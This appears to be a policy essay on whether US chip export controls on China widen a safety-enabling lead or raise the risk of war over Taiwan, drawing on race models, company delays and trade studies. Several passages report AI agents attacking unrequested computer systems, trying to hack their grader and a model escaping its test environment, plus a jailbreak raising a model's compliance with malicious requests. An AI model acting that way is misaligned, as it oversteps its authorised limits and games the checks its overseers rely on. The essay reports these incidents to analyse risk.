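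Export controls widen the gap by holding back the follower, China. At an enmity of 0.5, each extra 0.05 of gap lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, until it reaches zero at a gap of 0.5. But the controls may also increase China's enmity. Suppose they widen the gap from 0.25 to 0.30 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.65. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.46, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 54%. In this model, the controls help only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase China's enmity.

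### Which rival sets the leader's pace?

When there are more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the team in second place. This weakens the case for the controls, because the leader and the runner-up are usually both American. Dario Amodei, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, pushing the best Chinese developer from three months behind to seven does not relieve the pressure on Anthropic.

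That conclusion depends on all rivals being equally hostile, which Armstrong and colleagues assume for simplicity. If enmity differs between rivals, the same calculation gives a maximum safety level for each one, and the leader is limited to the lowest. For example, an American rival that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese rival that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.3. Slowing the Chinese rival would then make the leader more careful until that rival was 0.5 behind, after which the American rival would be the tighter limit.

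The controls might also help by reducing the number of serious competitors. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the runner-up is more likely to be close when there are more teams. Nobody knows which companies will be ahead when superintelligence is near, so keeping Chinese developers out of contention makes a close finish somewhat less likely, even if it changes nothing for the companies leading now.

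### What later models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, describes how reliably better performance wins the race. A state with a lead of *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). If *k* is 0.5, the state wins 73% of the time when *m* is 2 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 10.

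More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. The authors expect decisiveness to be high when developers can predict what their effort will produce. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and they later tested one even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. AI developers now plan on more compute giving better models, so the AI race is probably closer to the bomb race of 1942 than to that of 1939.

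Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that knowing a rival's capabilities can either reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In the example they plot, openness makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also do harm. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Exaggerating the strength of Chinese AI could similarly make American developers rush, whatever the true gap.

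Very hostile followers are the main exception to the rule that a wider gap is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. This is plausibly because a state that dreads losing, and cannot win while being careful, has little to lose by deploying something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state's own precautions then protect it less. Chip controls would slow such tests in China but would not make them safer.

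*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models the choice more simply. Two countries each decide whether to proceed carefully or hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country hurries, both also lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one hurries, the careful country has a probability *x*, less than one half, of building AGI first.

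A country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by hurrying while the other is careful. If this gain is more than *c*, the loss from the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both hurry although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution is stable as long as each expects the other to be careful. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 18, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a coordination game if *c* is 25.

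Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, but their condition suggests how a long lead could make caution worthwhile. If the United States were so far ahead that hurrying raised its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points instead of 30, hurrying would gain it 3, less than either of those costs. It would then do better to be careful if China was careful too. If China hurried anyway, caution would gain the United States nothing in this model, because one country hurrying is enough to impose the whole cost on both. That assumption is pessimistic, since a careful winner might in reality build a safe system, and Abraham and colleagues list it among the model's limitations.

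They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Caution is easier to sustain while arrival is unlikely, because the ordinary returns from steady progress still matter. As arrival gets closer, the prize for being first outweighs those returns. A lead may therefore be hardest to use for safety just when safety work is most valuable.

Companies face a similar problem. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, they prefer to stop only if their rivals stop too, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026). If they cannot quickly tell whether their rivals have stopped, each waits for the others to stop first.

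There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, but found no difference between maximums of 60% and 90%.

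In an unplanned analysis, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices when both players in the pair had just played safe. The effect was weak, reaching statistical significance in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way. If developers behave at all like these players, a lead helps a careful leader stay careful but does not make a reckless one more careful. The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe play much better than the size of the lead did.

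### The case for a lead as time to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for using a lead to improve safety in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises the argument and then criticises it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete hard, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to do extra work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He thought this would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better successors. He also thought the United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

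By September 2026 Amodei thought that moment was close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

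Amodei also argued that extra time is worth more now than in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause. Models then could barely deceive people or act on their own, so researchers had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

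If the controls have delayed Chinese models by about four months, as the rough calculation in the previous section suggests, they have provided between a sixth and a third of the time Amodei wants. Even the whole American lead of about seven months is shorter than he wants, and the United States cannot use all of it and stay ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be long enough, but it depends on policy changes that may not happen.

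Amodei's plan combines the controls with three other steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The agreement among companies addresses the problem that the leading American developer has a close American rival. If every American developer had to slow down together, the lead that mattered would be the one over China, and the controls would help make the slowdown possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

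*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation to put this into effect. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and it would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. Amodei still opposed a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wanted to keep the export controls.

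One proposal would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. That is between a quarter and nearly half of a seven-month lead, and 90-day waits over three generations of models would add up to nine months. The lead would shrink by less than this, because companies could do other work during the wait and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. In any slowdown, a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries can't continue at full speed after the leader stops. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, since he doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself.

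### Have developers spent their lead on safety?

Anthropic has used some of the lead to work on safety, postponing the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, or about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and WPXI reports that it will continue if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of specialists to security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Much of this work protects the company's models against theft, which helps to preserve the lead and prevent misuse but does less to ensure that a superintelligence would do what its developers want.

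Anthropic is also trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. It also points out that no outsider saw the original training schedule, so nobody can check the six-week delay, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The company released new products on schedule throughout the autumn.

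These are fair criticisms of the evidence, though Tech Trenches itself accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions a longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay made news, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay didn't worry investors.

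In August, OpenAI paused some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited a security incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Neither reason involves China, so OpenAI might have paused even with a shorter lead.

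Other companies have been less willing. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman told staff in September that the company might slow down together with other developers, but that some might refuse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's caution with Meta's haste. Even Anthropic's delays have to be weighed against its faster pace of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

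Developers have spent weeks or a few months of their lead on safety, mostly after something alarming happened, though outsiders can verify little of this. The time spent is well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. These cases are still better evidence than existed in 2024, when Aschenbrenner could only predict that a leader would use its lead this way.

The American government has shown less interest in slowing down. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump responded to the calls for restraint in September by saying that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration has taken some steps in the other direction. Amodei notes that a White House accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and that the government has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.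 But a president who measures success by the size of the lead has little reason to make companies give up any of it.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how people can use the fear of losing a lead to argue against safety rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that state rules would make the country lose the race with China. The ban did not become law. Abiri thinks this reasoning fails even by its own standard, because AI advantages disappear within months while the loss of safety rules may last. His evidence that advantages are brief is a gap in test scores rather than an estimate of time, but estimates of the lead in months are also fairly short.

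### Does seeking a lead feed the race?

Critics of the argument for a lead think that trying to get one makes AI more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that would justify a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war, loss of control of AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This corresponds to the coordination game in RAND's model, in which fear that a rival will rush can be enough to cause the race.

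Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the public statements one would expect, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges that people and organisations associated with the United States have created most of the story of such a race. China might start racing if its leaders came to believe the story. Rendall and colleagues treat the loosening of the chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, which implies that strict controls would look more like racing.

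They also question Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States would use its victory to establish a safety regime. They argue that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. On this view, a US lead would not necessarily make AI safer, because Washington has not committed to using it for that purpose. Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not attack first, which a later section examines.

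Supporters of the controls can reply that a government can restrict its rival and restrain its own companies at the same time, as Amodei proposes. They can add that without the controls, American developers would still race one another and the Chinese government would still want a strong AI industry. These replies work against the claim that controls must lead to a race, but they are weaker against the claim that controls make one more likely, because officials have to justify the controls to the public by describing China as a threat, which makes it harder to ask American companies to slow down.

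Whether a longer lead makes AI safer depends partly on how much the competitors fear losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a risk above 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1, where even a fairly large lead leaves a high chance of disaster. Calling AI a contest that only one country can survive could therefore cancel some of the safety that a longer lead provides.

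### Who gains power from a longer lead?

A long enough lead might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Which state held that power would then matter a great deal. Anthropic argues that it must be a democracy, because powerful AI could let an authoritarian government rule without relying on human enforcers. The Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and monitor minorities in Xinjiang, and it has sold such technology to other authoritarian governments. Anthropic also expects the political system that builds the most advanced AI to shape the rules for using it.

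Anthropic gains commercially from the controls, so it has less reason to emphasise the danger that its own country, or a company like itself, might misuse a monopoly. That does not make its description of Chinese repression wrong.

Rendall and colleagues, citing Katzke and Futerman, argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. American courts, elections and a free press make this less likely, but they have never had to restrain someone with that much power. A foreign rival of similar strength would offer some protection, and a longer American lead weakens that protection.

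Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose that without the controls there is a 30% chance of an American monopoly, a 10% chance of a Chinese one, and a 60% chance of neither. With the controls, the chances are 45%, 5% and 50%. Suppose also that a Chinese monopoly would have a 50% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and an American one a 10% chance. The controls then lower the total risk of permanent tyranny from 8% to 7%. If the chance for an American monopoly is 20% instead, the controls raise the total risk from 11% to 11.5%.

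With these numbers, the controls reduce the danger only if an American monopoly is less than a third as likely as a Chinese one to become a permanent tyranny. An American monopoly has to be that much safer because the controls raise the overall chance of a monopoly. The threshold would be easier to meet if the controls mainly put the United States in first place instead of China, and harder if the United States would have won anyway and the controls only made its victory more complete.

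### Are American developers more careful than Chinese ones?

Slowing China would raise the risk of losing control of AI if Chinese developers were more careful than American ones and had a real chance of finishing first. The published evidence suggests they are less careful. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's CAISI found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An independent test of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 2026 found that it refused dangerous requests about such weapons much less often than leading American models did.

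Chinese developers also often release their model weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. These findings are good evidence that slowing Chinese developers reduces misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because refusing a malicious user is a different skill from remaining under human direction. A laboratory may also run unpublished tests. All of these figures come from a company and a government with an interest in the result, but that is not a reason to think the test results are false.

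American safety practice has serious failures of its own. The agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and Amodei says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. It is unclear whether American companies have more such incidents, or have stronger models and report more of what goes wrong. The companies also haven't given outside evaluators everything they promised. thezvi writes that evaluators don't have the full access an employee has, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

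China has national rules for generative AI, while the U.S. Congress has not passed a comparable law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow these rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. But the rules emphasize political content and exempt systems not offered to the public, so they would do little to stop a laboratory from losing control of an unreleased model. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for that law and keeps another that it actually uses.

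On balance, American companies appear to do more about extreme risks than Chinese companies, mostly by choice, but the Chinese government has more power to make its companies address them if it decides they are serious. Because the American lead in safety is mostly voluntary, it could disappear if competition gets harder, while the Chinese government, which already licenses AI services, could tighten its requirements quickly.

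### When would slowing China lower the risk from AI?

The chance of losing control of the first superintelligence depends on who builds it and how careful that developer is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer has a 10% chance of being first, and that the risk of losing control is 40% if China is first and 30% if the United States is. The total risk is then 31%. If export controls halve China's chance of being first and change nothing else, the total risk falls to 30.5%.

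If American developers also use their longer lead to cut their own risk from 30% to 25%, the total falls to about 26%. But if the controls intensify the race and American risk rises from 30% to 32%, the total rises to about 32%. A rise in American risk of just over half a percentage point would cancel the benefit of making China less likely to win. If Chinese developers were safer than American ones, with a risk of 20%, halving their chance of winning would raise the total from 29% to 29.5%.

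American conduct therefore matters much more than Chinese conduct, as long as the United States is the likely winner. Slowing China lowers the risk of losing control of AI if it leads American developers to take more care. They are most likely to do so if they must all slow down together, since otherwise each still has to worry about the others. It also helps if China does not become so hostile that its hostility outweighs the longer lead. The controls' effect on misuse is more dependable because it does not rely on American restraint.

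Events in 2026 give some support to the optimistic case, since two leading companies accepted real delays under a president who wanted to win the AI race. But the delays were short and voluntary. A law requiring every American developer to wait 60 to 90 days between model generations would do more than any tightening of the chip rules to turn the American lead into time for safety.

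## Does cutting off trade in chips make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The controls could also affect existential risk by changing the chance of a war. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and might fight to defend it. Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, so export controls on chips can change what each side would gain or lose from an attack.

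No study isolates the effect of chip controls on the probability of war. Research on trade in general suggests the effect is small, and Taiwan's elections and the readiness of China's armed forces probably matter far more. But losing access to chips might matter more than their share of trade implies.

### Why trade might prevent a war or cause one

Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade promotes peace because countries that trade more have more to lose if war interrupts it. Realists reply that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable and may fight to seize the supplies it fears losing. Snyder (2015) notes that considerable evidence supports each view in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review of Dale Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War*.

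Copeland argues that the risk of war depends on how much trade a state expects in future. Suppose trade with a rival is worth 10 a year. If a leader expects it to continue for ten years, a war that ends it loses 100 in trade. If the leader expects the rival to cut it off after one more year, the same war loses only 10, even though current trade is the same. A country that trades little now might also stay peaceful because it expects sanctions to end. Expectations are hard to measure, so Copeland relied on case studies of 40 conflicts among major powers.

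On this theory, the riskiest policy is to threaten to cut off a country that still depends heavily on the trade. The United States has given Beijing mixed signals about what to expect, with the near-total ban of 2022, then the reopening of H200 sales, and then the remote-access rule.

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) models why rational governments might fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. Each government knows more than its rival about how it would fare in a war, and each has a reason to exaggerate its prospects to win concessions. If both exaggerate too much, the talks fail. In the model, the chance that a dispute ends peacefully is proportional to *D*²/*V*², where *D* is what the two countries together would lose by fighting and *V* measures how uncertain each is about the other's prospects in a war.

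*D* includes the trade that a war would end. If the controls reduced *D* by 5% and changed nothing else, the chance of a peaceful settlement would fall by about a tenth, for example from 80% to 72%. But most of the harm from a war between nuclear powers would be death and destruction, so cutting off the trade in AI chips would presumably reduce *D* by much less than 5%.

### What statistical studies find

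*The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) studied pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992 and found that those with closer economic ties had fewer militarised disputes, which include shows of force as well as wars. Disputes were also rarer when one country was much stronger than the other. This second finding favours the controls if they help keep the United States well ahead.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that from 1870 to 1938, low to moderate economic dependence between countries made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. She found no effect on wars, but her data included only 14 wars, so she could have missed an effect.

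Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by the size of their economies, while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. A country that trades little with anyone can still do most of that trade with one partner, so it can score high on Barbieri's measure and low on Oneal and Russett's. The results also depend on which pairs of countries are studied. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal, 1999) found no link between trade and peace across all pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992, but it did find one among neighbours and pairs that include a major power, which are the relevant pairs for a war over Taiwan.

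Conflict also reduces trade, which makes it hard to tell whether trade prevents conflict. Martin and colleagues estimate that a military conflict cuts trade between the two sides by more than 35%, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover. Countries that expect to fight may also stop trading beforehand. To limit this problem, Martin and colleagues compared conflicts with trade four years earlier and controlled for many other differences between countries.

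The researchers found that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, but that trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely, because each then depends less on the other. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the growth of both kinds of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the chance of conflict from 3.67% to 4.46%. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, as the United States and China are. The finding that trade between two countries reduces conflict was the less certain of the two. It disappeared when the researchers compared each pair only with itself over time, which they attribute to errors in the trade data.

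The newest large study, *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger effect. It used data from 1962 to 2014, when air transport improved relative to shipping. This increased trade more between some countries than others, for reasons that had little to do with politics, so the study could separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade. More trade made conflicts both less likely and less intense. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, doubling trade between two countries cuts the probability of conflict by roughly 30%.

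These results allow a rough estimate of the effect of losing trade. If doubling trade always cuts the risk by 30%, halving it raises the risk by 43%. The effect was much smaller in one of Martin and colleagues' simulations, which returned trade between neighbours to its 1970 level, a cut of about 60% for a typical pair. The chance of conflict rose only from 4.46% to 4.81%. The table applies both results to smaller cuts, assuming the relationship has the same form at every level of trade.

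| Cut in trade between two countries | Rise in conflict risk, from Feng and colleagues' result | Rise in conflict risk, from Martin and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 43% | 6% |

These increases are relative, so if the chance of a war over the next decade were 5%, a 3% rise would bring it to 5.15%. AI chips would be a small part of trade between the United States and China even without the controls, so the first row is probably closest to the controls' direct effect.

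That estimate could be too low. The studies count a dollar of AI chips the same as a dollar of soybeans, although a government may care much more about the chips. They also measure changes in trade from every cause, and China may react differently when a rival cuts off trade on purpose. But the estimate could also be too high, because many of the conflicts in the data were only shows of force, and a war between nuclear powers would need a much stronger cause.

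### What would a war cost China in chips?

Taiwan's chip industry gives it some protection, often called the "silicon shield", because an attack would stop factories whose chips China also needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that the export controls weaken this protection. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and the controls keep most of those out of China, so China has less to lose if the factories stop.

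The controls have removed only part of China's economic reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, because they don't cover most of the chips Taiwan makes, including the processors in phones and laptops. An industry study from 2021 estimated that losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year would cost electronics companies worldwide $490 billion in revenue. China is one of the two largest chip markets, so it would bear a large share of that loss.

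A war would probably also cut Chinese companies off at once from the AI compute they rent in other countries, which is about 36% of their total by ChinaTalk's central estimates. The chips inside China would keep working. The remote-access rule could end many of these rentals in peacetime, and China would then have less to lose by attacking. Selling H200s to China would have the opposite effect if Beijing allowed the imports, because Chinese companies would come to rely on further deliveries.

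### What would China gain by stopping the factories?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that China could gain from cutting the United States off from Taiwan's chips. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and has promised to invest more than $100 billion there, but for years it will have to send chips back to Taiwan for packaging. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's factories before 2030. An attack before then would therefore damage American AI more than a later one, which gives China a reason to attack sooner.

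They think political aims, rather than chips, will remain the most important influence on China's decision about whether to go to war, and that Chinese leaders may consider talk of human-level AI overblown. The risk of war would increase if those leaders came to believe that China was falling permanently behind, a motive the next section examines.

Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would help China more by keeping its compute gap with the United States from growing than by closing it. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents of compute at the start of 2026, while ChinaTalk's estimates put the total inside China at about 1.8 million. Even if a war completely halted the supply of new chips to the United States and Chinese factories made a million H100-equivalents a year, which is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of everything they had produced so far, China would need about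 twelve years to catch up.

### Are chips important enough to decide the question?

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in late 2022 that chips give China no strong reason either to invade or to refrain. China could not keep TSMC's factories running if it captured them, because the fighting would probably damage them, many engineers would leave, and the United States and its allies could withhold essential supplies. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines is one of at least 50 bottlenecks in the industry, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

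Defense Priorities considers the silicon shield weak because a war would do far more damage than a shortage of chips. It cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35%. If China were willing to accept that loss to take Taiwan, losing some chips as well would be unlikely to stop it.

The argument about capture is convincing, but it does not refute the argument about denial, because stopping the factories would be enough for China to keep the chips from the United States. The argument about deterrence holds for a government that has already decided to accept almost any loss. An undecided leader might still give some weight to one more loss, particularly if the shortage would hold back the technology he cared about most.

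Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argues that China's continued dependence on foreign chips helps deter a war. Defense Priorities accepts a limited version of this, arguing that if the loss of Taiwan's chips can deter China at all, China will probably wait until it can make its own before it seriously considers an attack.

If Pottinger is right, the ban on selling chips and the restrictions on chip-making machinery have opposite effects on the risk of war. The ban reduces China's dependence now and sends Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers, while the machinery restrictions prolong that dependence by delaying the day when China can supply itself. Ben Thompson's proposal to sell the chips but withhold the machines would keep China dependent for longest, so it would be the best version of the controls for peace, but it would do less to slow Chinese AI.

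### Japan's oil and the Soviet Union's computers

The oil embargo on Japan is the best-known case of a trade cutoff shortly before a war. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in reserve. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. This fits Copeland's theory, since Japan's leaders expected no more American oil and knew that each month they waited would leave them weaker.

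Chip controls are less likely to provoke an attack than the oil embargo on Japan was. A data centre can use the same chips for years, while a navy needs a constant supply of oil. Japan could gain working oilfields by conquest, but China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order. Japan and the United States might also have gone to war without the embargo, which was a response to Japanese expansion. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. The embargo still shows that cutting off a supply can bring a war forward when it threatens a country's ability to fight. Chip controls pose a less immediate threat to China's armed forces, though Chinese leaders might see it differently if they thought AI was about to decide the military balance.

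For more than forty years of the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc without provoking a war. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted computers, telecommunications systems and some machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with today's controls, judges that CoCom's restrictions probably mattered but that it is hard to say how much. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of the controls estimated that the electronics restrictions had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

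The Soviet Union responded to export controls with smuggling, espionage and purchases through other countries. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced than any the country had made before. Investigators traced them to milling machinery that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold in breach of the controls. China has used some of the same methods to get AI chips. For a government that wants foreign technology, these methods involve far less expense and risk than war.

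CoCom is a closer comparison than 1941 in one important respect, because both sides had nuclear weapons for nearly all the time it was in force. But the Soviet economy had never depended much on Western technology, so CoCom took less from it than the chip controls take from China. The Soviet Union also didn't claim any territory where its rival's most important supplies were made, as China claims Taiwan.

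*Hard Then, Harder Now* also describes how American officials pushed for wider controls when they felt more threatened, for example after the outbreak of the Korean War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Controls and the danger of war can therefore rise together without one causing the other. Anyone who tried to measure the effect of the chip controls by comparing their dates with those of crises over Taiwan would face the same problem.

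### Has China's retaliation been escalation or bargaining?

China has mostly answered American trade measures with trade measures of its own. Its greatest leverage comes from its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025, it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals. On 9 October, it announced much wider restrictions, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

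That exchange ended in a deal when Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed that each side would suspend its newest restrictions for a year. They met again in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. In November, China extended its suspension of mineral curbs despite the new remote-access rule.

China has also proposed export controls on AI. Its draft of 16 October 2026 would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft does not cover access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. These limits suggest that China is not trying to do as much damage as possible.

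So far this looks more like bargaining than a path to war. Each side has threatened to withhold something the other needs, then backed away from the most damaging steps. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* reports that governments worldwide have increasingly used economic coercion in place of military confrontation over the past decade. It also finds that retaliation adds to the loss of trade over several months. If the two sides kept retaliating until they had little left to withhold from each other, they would also have less to lose from a war.

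US arms for Taiwan have become part of the bargaining with Beijing. Since his May trip there, Trump has held back approval of an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and has called it a "negotiating chip", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The delay may calm relations with Beijing for now, but it leaves Taiwan with fewer weapons to deter an attack.

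### How likely is a war, as of late 2026?

In early November 2026 China sent more than 100 ships into the western Pacific and the waters around Taiwan, and practised strikes on military targets and cities. It did not announce the exercise. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that it was larger than the drills China had held around the island nearly a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. On 2 November Taiwan counted 49 Chinese military aircraft, the most on any day of the year. Taiwan's government had warned in August, in its annual review of the Chinese threat, that Beijing was strengthening its control of the air and sea nearby, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026).

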